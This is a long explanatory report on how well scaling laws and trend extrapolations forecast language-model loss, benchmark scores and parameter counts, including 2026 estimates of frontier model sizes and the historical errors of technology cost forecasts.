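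These percentages make the forecasts seem more accurate than they are, because most of a language model's loss is a floor that no model can get below. The re-fitted Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.99 for the best split of GPT-3's budget, of which 1.82 is the floor and only 0.17 can still fall. Ten times the compute would lower the total to 1.93, so a forecast of no improvement would be wrong by only 3 percent. On the same formula, a 1 percent error in loss corresponds to nearly a factor of two in compute, and a 0.2 percent error to about 14 percent. By this standard, Marin's 0.2 percent error is a good result, while an error of 1 or 2 percent may be too large to help a developer choose between two designs.

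The published record probably also makes scaling-law forecasts look more accurate than they are. Companies announce few forecasts in advance and have little reason to disclose the ones that fail. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped registering predictions before large training runs would become a common goal, but it released its own GPT-4 forecasts only with the results.

A large run can also go wrong in ways that a scaling law doesn't cover, because a forecast made from small runs assumes that the large run will be equally stable. In 2025 Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model by scaling up the method it had used for a smaller one. Marin reports that training went as expected for about 70,000 steps, but with many more sudden spikes in loss than before. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes several corrections that the developers had to make to stabilize the run,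 including a change of model design. The finished model still beat Google's similar-sized Gemma 3 on 24 of 42 tests.

### How fitting choices change the forecast

Different formulas fitted to the same data can give noticeably different predictions. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits formulas to the 221 published Chinchilla models with up to 4 billion parameters and uses them to predict the loss of the larger ones. An ordinary power law was off by 1.34 percent on average, and a formula that allows the trend to curve was off by 0.79 percent. The largest model predicted had only about four times as many parameters as the largest one used in the fit, so the test provides little evidence about extrapolating a thousandfold.

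*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty in the exponent matters more the further a forecast extends, and that the unknown loss floor adds to the uncertainty. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the removable part of the loss is off by 2 percent after a tenfold increase in compute, 7 percent after a thousandfold increase and 10 percent after a ten-thousandfold increase. Forecasts of model size or training data are even more sensitive to the exponent because no fixed floor dampens the error. Meta's published constants for Llama 3, an exponent of 0.53 and a multiplier of 0.29, give 10.5 trillion training tokens at the planned budget, while Meta's own forecast was 16.55 trillion. Rounding explains part of the gap, since adding 0.01 to the exponent multiplies the result by 1.8.

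Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested which choices matter most when using models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of models of up to 268 million. How they counted parameters made little difference to the accuracy of the predictions, but how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate, mattered a great deal. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, a law appeared but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models need a thorough search because few combinations suit them. At 4 million parameters, 8 percent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28 percent at 134 million.

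Lourie and colleagues found that, even with careful tuning, predictions from separate samples of 128 runs agreed well near the data but diverged farther out, mostly because each sample implied a different floor. Assumptions about the floor can also reverse a conclusion. When they compared two ways of arranging the layers in a transformer, the design that did worse in the experiments appeared to overtake the other at larger sizes if each had its own floor, but never caught up if both had the same one. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

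The usual formula, the Chinchilla form, can also err consistently in one direction. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), it overestimated the loss of the largest models tested, which had about 1.1 billion parameters.

### How a smooth loss gives an uneven score

A benchmark score can change suddenly while loss falls steadily. Suppose that a test asks for answers ten tokens long and gives credit only if all ten are right. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss on each token:

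| Compute | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), and the probability of getting all ten tokens right is that probability raised to the tenth power. On a test of 100 questions, the first five models would score about 0, 2, 14, 37 and 61. Someone who saw only the first two scores might see a plateau and conclude that the method did not work.

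Multiple-choice tests can produce a reversal. The usual way to score them is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options and take the highest as its answer. Suppose that one wrong option is tempting:

| Compute | Probability of the right option | Loss on the right option | Probability of the tempting option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.0 | 4% | right |
| 10 | 10% | 2.3 | 14% | wrong |
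| 100 | 20% | 1.6 | 8% | right |

The loss on the right option can fall by the same amount with each increase in scale while the model's answer switches from right to wrong and back. This can happen because the model also gives probability to text outside the listed options, so the right option and a wrong one can both become more likely at once. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the main reason that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. To forecast a score, one has to predict the probability of the wrong options as well as the right one.

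On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The organisers of a competition had selected the task because of that earlier trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a decline for GPT-4, but its performance improved.

### How many tests follow a predictable curve?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). Scores closely fit a simple function of loss on 18 of the tests, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

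The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On a conversational question-answering test, one of two training datasets seemed to give better scores for the same loss when the researchers measured loss on web text, but the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten tests that both groups had used, and found different trends on three. Scores on one of the three, a test of common-sense questions, followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other.

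Some of the 61 percent of tests outside the 39 percent figure may still be predictable. The figure treats S-shaped curves as irregular, though a better formula might capture them. Some tests also show no trend only because the models are too similar. A reading test showed no trend in one of the two studies, but the trend was clearer in the other, whose models covered a wider range of loss.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula, a series of power laws joined at bends. With one bend it is

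y = a + b × x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1 × f)

Here y is the score or error and x is compute, data or model size. Once the limit a is subtracted, the line on a logarithmic chart has slope −c0 before the bend at x = d and −(c0 + c1) after it. A small f makes the bend sharp. The formula can describe jumps and reversals, which an ordinary power law can't. Compared with four simpler formulas, it gave the best extrapolation on 15 of 20 language tasks and 50 of 72 image tasks. The best of five forecasts can still be inaccurate, and the extra constants require more data. Caballero and colleagues tried to predict GPT-3's scores from its seven smaller versions and found that seven points were too few for many tests.

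They also found a limit that more data of the same kind would not remove. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers and plotted error against the number of training examples. The curve bent sharply at around 415 examples, but the formula predicted the rest of it only if the data included runs with at least 720. In a simulation without random noise, the formula still needed data up to 415 examples, because the curve before a sharp bend contains almost no sign of the bend.

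In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) give the strongest reply to the claim that test scores are unreliable. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores directly from training compute (C). Their formula, −log(score) = A/C^α, is close to the one OpenAI used for HumanEval. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the score for guessing. Errors on 12 benchmarks averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems.

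They also tested a broken power law with one bend, which had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate than the other on six of the benchmarks, so the added flexibility didn't clearly help here. Predicting directly from compute worked better than a two-step forecast like Meta's, in which errors from the first step carry over into the second.

However, the Apple forecasts extended to only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, far less than the GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing. This is sensible when small models give noisy results, but it means they tested how well scores can be predicted after an ability has appeared, not whether its appearance can be predicted.

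Averages over many tests should be easier to predict than single tests, because errors in different directions partly cancel. If forecasts for 17 tests are each typically off by 4 points, and the errors are unrelated, the average of the 17 will typically be off by about 1 point. The errors don't cancel this way when they share a cause, such as a change in the training data. The same averaging happens within a benchmark. OpenAI noted that larger models sometimes do worse on individual HumanEval problems, even though the average follows a smooth curve. A forecast of an average is less useful for judging a particular ability, such as finding security flaws.

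### Are sudden abilities real?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected 137 "emergent" abilities that small models lacked and larger models had. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their criterion, a model performs no better than chance until it reaches a certain scale, and then does much better. If such jumps are common and come without warning, forecasts from small models will miss some of the most important changes.

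Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. According to *Emergence* (2025), they found that many jumps disappeared when they used better statistics or a continuous measure, which gives partial credit. The table of ten-token answers above shows the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, but the test records only whether that score has passed a threshold. The test result jumps from 0 to 1 even though nothing inside the model changed suddenly.

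This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp increases even in a continuous measure, the probability that a model assigns to the correct token. Models of the same size acquired an ability at different points in training, or not at all, depending on their random starting values. If so, one small model's failure is weak evidence about another model of the same size, let alone a larger one. A forecaster could then at best estimate the probability that an ability will appear.

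A model's loss can fall smoothly even if its abilities appear suddenly. The model may learn thousands of separate skills, each quite abruptly but at a different time, so that the average across skills changes gradually. Scores would then jump on a test that depends on one skill and rise steadily on a test that draws on many. Recall of obscure facts seems to draw on many, since Li (2026) found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that it rises steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count.

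Whether smaller models give any warning of a jump matters more to forecasters than whether the jump is "real". When the scoring method causes the jump, a continuous measure can reveal progress early, but forecasters still have to work out when that progress will produce a usable result, since a program with one wrong line may not run.

Some jumps in capability come from how people use models rather than from training scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. A scaling law based on training compute could not have predicted this improvement. The report adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and cannot yet say whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

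## How large are the leading models in 2026, and how is that known?

The largest leading model of 2026 with published total and active sizes is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their models' sizes, and the best outside estimates can be three times too high or too low. The growth rate is also uncertain. Depending on which model is used as the starting point, total size has doubled every eight months, doubled every seven years or not grown at all.

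### Sizes that developers have disclosed

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, gives both figures for its model in *Kimi K3* and released the weights in July 2026, so anyone can check the count. DeepSeek also published both figures for V4-Pro. 虎嗅网's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026) gives them for DeepSeek's earlier V3, and allthings.how's *Kimi K2.6* gives them for the last version of Kimi K2, which is the same size as the first.

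| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Reports on other new models often give only the total parameter count. In October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion (Darth Sahara (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash получила 552 млрд параметров и контекст до 1 млн токенов*). A weak source, the post *从1.6万亿到5万亿* on the Chinese investors' site 东方财富网, lists 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.8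 Max and 1.6 trillion for Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

Elon Musk's company xAI has stated the sizes of some models without publishing the details. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that Grok V9-Medium finished training in June with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model xAI was then selling. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. That implies that Grok 3, released in February 2025, had 3 trillion, slightly more than Kimi K3. If both statements are right, xAI's main model in mid-2026 had about a sixth as many parameters as Grok 4.

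### How the starting model sets the trend

Each row of this table measures growth up to Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| Starting model | Date | Total parameters | Growth to Kimi K3 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 16 times | 1.5 years |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.75 times | 6.8 years |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (reported) | 1.6 times | 5.2 years |
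| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 4.2 times | 9 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion (implied by Musk) | 0.9 times | no growth |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 2.8 times | 8 months |

The first row compares a dense model with a mixture of experts, so much of the sixteenfold growth comes from the change in design. Active parameters fell over the same period, from 175 billion to 104 billion. The last row is the most direct comparison because it covers one developer and one type of model, but it spans only a year. Moonshot more than tripled the active count in that year, so the growth did not come only from adding rarely used experts.

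A growth trend that starts from DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 also measures something different from one that starts from GPT-4, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had less computing power than the American companies and were building up from a smaller base. *Kimi K3* reports that the model still trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Calculating a trend for the strongest models therefore requires parameter counts that nobody has published.

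### Estimates from price and speed

When a model serves many users at once, nearly every expert is needed for some user's next token, so the chips must read most of the model from memory at each step, which limits the speed. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips takes about 30 milliseconds to read its entire memory. If a model's weights fill half of that memory, each step takes at least 15 milliseconds, and a user gets at most 67 tokens a second unless the model produces several tokens per step. A developer can raise the speed by using more chips or serving fewer users, but each token then costs more. Price and speed together therefore give a rough upper limit on a model's size.

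Erdil used this method in December 2024 to estimate the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at up to 55 tokens a second, while GPT-4o cost $10 and ran at 100 to 150. In Epoch AI's model of the cost of serving scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on H200s, at $3 per chip-hour, GPT-4o's price and speed fitted a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil thought this could easily be off by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 and was slower, at 60 tokens a second, which suggested about 400 billion parameters.

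Price is a poor guide to a model's size unless the speed at which it runs and the type of chip are also known. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, the same as Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet Kimi K3 is seven times Sonnet's estimated size. Profit margins add to the uncertainty. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin on API sales at over 85 percent in July 2026, which would make the price at least 6.7 times the cost.

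A price cut can also have more than one explanation. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 but $25 for Claude Opus 4.5, which also ran faster. Anthropic may have made the model much smaller. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, thinks the model may instead have stayed the same size and moved to Amazon chips with more memory in each group of linked chips.

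The number of active parameters is hard to estimate even when a developer has described the model's design. Before Moonshot disclosed Kimi K3's active count, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* put it at 50 billion, less than half the true figure. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and 16/896 of its 2.8 trillion parameters is exactly 50 billion. That calculation gives too low a figure because it counts every parameter as part of an expert, whereas the disclosed totals imply that about 55 billion are in parts of the model that every token passes through.

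### Estimates from obscure facts

Bojie Li's 2026 test starts from the idea that a model can't work out the founding year of a little-known museum by reasoning. It has to have stored the fact, and storage takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. In the current version, which drops 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The published estimates imply this line:

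accuracy = 0.159 × log10(parameters in billions) + 0.242

Size explains 91 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). Li estimates the size of an undisclosed model by solving the fitted equation for parameter count. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6 percent of the questions correctly, so the base-10 logarithm of its parameter count in billions is (0.826 − 0.242)/0.159, or 3.67, which gives 4.7 trillion parameters. Each additional percentage point of accuracy raises the estimate by 16 percent.

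Li checked the method by leaving out each known model in turn and predicting its size from the other 92. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of the predictions were within a factor of three. The 90 percent interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction:

| Model | Accuracy | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
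| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74–753 billion |

The estimate in the last row is almost certainly too low. Recent Claude models often decline to answer when they are unsure, and the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Li therefore treats the figures for such models as lower bounds.

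Even for models that do answer, the intervals may be too narrow for the largest models. Only two sizes in the calibration set, those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the Kimi K2 series, reach a trillion parameters, so most of the estimates in the table extrapolate the fitted line beyond nearly all the data. The R² of 0.91 is also high partly because the models range so widely in size. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain only 67 percent of the variation, and active parameters explain 41 percent.

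The estimates have changed a lot. The first version of the test put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, two reviewers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the scoring had inflated the results of small models and that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li replied under the username bojieli with results from several alternative scoring rules. When Li calibrated only on mixture-of-experts models and penalised wrong answers as heavily as right ones were rewarded, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 2.6 or 7.8 trillion, depending on whether a level's score could fall below zero. One set of choices gave 163 trillion for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li concluded that the original paper should have reported a range instead of a single number, and the current version does.

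The few available checks on closed models are mildly encouraging. Musk's statement implies that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, which is well inside the interval. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent, which corresponds on the line to about 620 billion parameters. That is a third of the reported 1.8 trillion and only just within the margin. GPT-4o's 65.4 percent gives about 390 billion, twice Erdil's estimate. Both methods estimate that GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4, but it is 63 percent of GPT-4's size by Li's test and only an eighth by Erdil's analysis. Kimi K3 would be a better check because its size is certain. It was released after Li's data ended, and the formula predicts a score of about 79 percent.

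One commenter on the review expects developers to spend less effort on very obscure facts, which would make the test underestimate the size of newer models. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using texts that every developer is likely to have, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The method measures how often a model predicts the next word correctly from excerpts of different lengths, combines hundreds of these measurements into one score, and fits a curve to 19 dense models of known size.

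Nikolić aims only for a lower bound on model size, and the bound held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in the validation. Such a bound can show that a model is large but not that it is small. Applying the method to 21 closed models showed signs of large growth between generations at some developers and of a fairly strict ceiling at others.

Many figures in circulation have no method behind them. 虎嗅网, for example, repeats an industry estimate, originally from the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion parameters. Without knowing how the estimate was made, nobody can say how wrong it might be, so it should not count as a data point in a trend.

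### Erdil's two predictions

In the first prediction about the expected recovery in model sizes, Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most successors to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have more parameters than GPT-4. Those successors were probably due in the first half of 2025.

The evidence suggests the prediction was correct but doesn't settle it. Grok 3 has more than 1.8 trillion parameters if Musk's figure is right. If the errors in Li's estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of exceeding that size is roughly 75 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of Opus 4. The figure for Opus may be low because it refused to answer some questions. All of them scored higher than GPT-4 on the test, although Opus did so only with reasoning switched on. Comparing scores directly avoids relying on GPT-4's unofficial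 size, but it assumes that models of different generations store facts equally well.

Erdil's second prediction gave a 60 percent chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after those models' first release. The period ends in 2028, so nobody can score it yet. Starting from 2 to 3 trillion parameters, sizes would have to reach 20 to 30 trillion to prove the prediction wrong, and Kimi K3 is far smaller than that.

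Companies are reported to be planning or training models of up to 10 trillion parameters, and even the largest of these would be only three to five times the starting size. 凤凰网 reports that in April 2026 Musk announced training runs of 6 and 10 trillion parameters, without saying which would become Grok 5. Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026 and was still unreleased on 7 December. According to 虎嗅网, DeepSeek plans a model of 8 trillion parameters, Alibaba is aiming for 5 to 10 trillion, and ByteDance is training one that could reach 10 trillion.

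### From 5 percent a year to 1.4 quadrillion

The research firm Omdia found that model sizes had grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021. Nesov, by contrast, projected in 2026 that the largest models would have 240 trillion parameters in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. The table compares these figures with what past trends would give, starting from Kimi K3.

| Basis | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
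| Omdia's 5 percent a year | 3.1 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| GPT-4 to Kimi K3 | 3.6 trillion | 5.4 trillion |
| GPT-3 to Kimi K3 | 6.9 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 | 22 trillion | 480 trillion |
| Nesov's projection | 240 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Omdia's rate is less surprising given that model size grew only 11 percent a year from the Switch Transformer to Kimi K3. Nesov works out what size would make the best use of the hardware that companies are likely to have, rather than extending a trend in sizes.

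If a developer wants r training tokens for each active parameter, the best active size for training compute C is N = √(C/6r). Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion tokens of distinct data exist. When a model of size N would need more than that, the developer repeats the data and enlarges the model by equal factors. If it would need 4.5 times the available data, for example, the developer makes 2.1 passes through the data and trains a model 2.1 times as large.

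| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^29 |
| Tokens wanted per active parameter | 120 | 240 | 240 |
| Data wanted | 160 trillion | 900 trillion | 3,000 trillion |
| Shortfall | none | 4.5 times | 15 times |
| Active parameters | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Total ÷ active | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

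The 2026 column is an estimate, which Nesov links to Mythos 5, a model Anthropic announced together with Claude Fable 5. If the two models are the same size, 10 trillion parameters is near the top of Li's interval and almost three times its central estimate.

Nesov assumes that one company will have 10 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2027 and will use 3 of them for three months to train a single model. The 2026 model used about 0.3 gigawatts by the same reckoning, so training power would have to grow tenfold in two years. Once training data runs short, the projected model size is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.75. Half the assumed compute would then give about 140 trillion parameters in 2028, still far above any of the past trends.

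A shortage of data makes the projected models larger. Without the shortage, the 2028 model would have about 110 trillion parameters, less than half the projected number. One reader objected that companies may have far more than 200 trillion tokens, counting video, images and code from their users. The same reader pointed to a newer scaling law in which the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, which would also favour smaller models. Nesov expects the ratio to stay roughly stable, but the value for dense models comes from Meta's work at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 500 times less compute than the 2028 model would use.

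The change from 8 to 30 total parameters per active one matters even more. Keeping the ratio at 8 would give about 75 trillion parameters in 2028. A ratio of 30 is realistic, since Kimi K3's is 27 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is 33. But Nesov concedes that inactive parameters help less when data is scarce, and the projection assumes data will be scarce in 2028.

A model must fit in memory that chips can read quickly. Nesov allows 37.5 milliseconds per step, which at three tokens per step gives a user 80 tokens a second, and reserves half of the memory for weights. Chips with faster memory can pass a request through more racks within those 37.5 milliseconds. At half a byte per parameter, one rack of NVIDIA's GB300 chips could then serve a model of up to 20 trillion parameters, and four of the planned Kyber racks with Rubin Ultra chips could serve one of about 440 trillion. Moonshot advises running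 Kimi K3 on 64 or more linked chips, which supports the idea that memory shapes what developers build. At half a byte each, Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than an eight-chip H200 server holds.

The 2028 limit depends on the design of NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra, which has reportedly changed. Nesov's figure of 110 terabytes per Kyber rack is consistent with the original four-die design, with 144 packages per rack and 16 memory stacks per package. If NVIDIA fills the same positions with two-die packages that have eight stacks each, four racks could serve only about 220 trillion parameters, slightly too few for the projected model. Developers could still use more memory per model by accepting slower answers, or they could turn to Google's or Amazon's chips.

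Whether customers would pay for such a model depends partly on its price. In 2024 Erdil estimated that a version of GPT-4 scaled up to 100 trillion parameters could run on the hardware of the time at $3,000 per million output tokens, and expected most customers to prefer models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer. Nesov calculates that the 240-trillion-parameter model could sell for $70 per million with a gross margin of 70 percent. Most of the projected saving comes from newer hardware and using only a thirtieth of the parameters for each token.

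The projection also includes an intermediate value of 30 trillion parameters for 2027, which is three times the largest size in the plans that 虎嗅网 and 凤凰网 describe.

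## How much error should a forecaster expect from trends like these?

In tests on the past costs of dozens of technologies, forecasts were typically off by about 50 percent after ten years and by a factor of nearly three after twenty. For transistor counts, which have half a century of data, a forecaster should expect to be off by a factor of two or three after ten years. The record of parameter counts up to 2022 was so short and uneven that even a thousandfold error after four years would not have been surprising. Training compute has been easier to forecast, although the best-known early estimate of its growth rate was far too high.

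### Tests on the past costs of technologies

A hindcast fits a trend to the data available in some past year, extends it, and compares the result with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, from transistors and DRAM to beer and solar panels. The data for each technology covered 10 to 39 years of production and inflation-adjusted costs.

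They compared six formulas, of which two matter most here. In a general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost depends on the number of units produced so far.

Moore: cost = B × e^(−at)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the gap between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of this gap was between 0.16 and 0.19 at the start and rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead. A starting value of 0.175 gives these typical errors:

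| Years ahead | Square root of the error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 2.9 |

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = A × e^(gt), the two formulas describe the same curve, with w = a/g, where w is the exponent in Wright's law and a is the rate at which cost falls in Moore's law. Production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, so one formula is a poor check on the other. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. The tests also somewhat favored Wright's law, because it predicts cost from a given level of production, and a real forecaster would have to predict production too.

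A formula combining time and production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Among the other five, the choice of formula mattered about a tenth as much as the choice of technology.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes in cost. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few of the records were long enough to test this. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a study of six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and trend formulas predicted.

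Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies from their analysis, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop, because the selection depends on the whole record. Their results therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and understate the risk that a trend will stop.

Both studies used costs, but the same review also describes a hindcast of transistor counts. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. Every processor in the test fell inside the forecast's error range. This mildly supports the method, since four years is only about two doublings and a wide enough error range would contain any result.

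### Where the error comes from

Farmer and Lafond treat the trend as a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm of the cost or count. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n, whose standard deviation is K:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average of the last m yearly changes. Those changes add up to the difference between the last value and the first, so the estimate is that difference divided by m. The same two-point calculation gave a doubling time of 2.03 years between the 4004 and Rubin.

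A forecast for τ years ahead adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. It can go wrong in two ways:

- The estimated drift is off by the average of m past shocks, which has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies this variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m.
- The next τ years bring τ new shocks, with a total variance of K²τ.

Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add:

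variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

When the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the period the data cover, m, the two parts of the expected error are equal. At longer horizons, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the growth rate.

The squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel out less than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond added a correlation parameter and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons. They chose that value to fit the errors, but they used the same value for all 53 technologies and 20 horizons.

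In their data, transistor prices fell by about 39 percent a year over 38 years, with K = 0.24 in natural logarithms. For a forecast ten years ahead, one standard deviation of error is therefore a factor of 2.4 if shocks are independent and 3.2 if they are correlated. At that rate of decline, the price would fall about 150-fold in ten years, so the larger error equals only 2.3 years of progress.

### Four years of data against fifty

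A forecaster can apply the formula to the chips and models in earlier sections by measuring growth in doublings. For parameters, the data are the sizes of the largest dense language model at the middle of each year from 2018 to 2022: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3 again and PaLM. The four yearly changes are 3.7, 6.9, 0 and 1.6 doublings. Their average is 3.0, and their standard deviation, which is the estimate of K, is also 3.0.

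The transistor record runs from the 4004 in 1971 to the H100 in 2022. The chips are two to seven years apart, and dividing each squared deviation from the trend by the number of years in its gap before averaging gives a K of 0.40 doublings. More than half the variance comes from the jump between 2000 and 2006, when the record switches from a desktop chip to a server chip with a huge cache, so K partly measures the choice of chips.

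| | Transistors, 1971–2022 | Parameters, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data (m) | 51 | 4 |
| Doublings per year | 0.49 | 3.0 |
| K, in doublings | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| One standard deviation, 1 year ahead | 1.3 times | 10 times |
| 4 years ahead | 1.8 times | 330 times |
| 10 years ahead | 2.6 times | 190,000 times |

Both trends have now run for four more years. The transistor trend gives 312 billion for 2026. Rubin's package has 8 percent more than that. Each of its dies has at most 168 billion, which is below the trend by a factor of 1.9, or slightly more than one standard deviation. Counting dies instead of packages therefore changes the result about as much as four years of ordinary noise.

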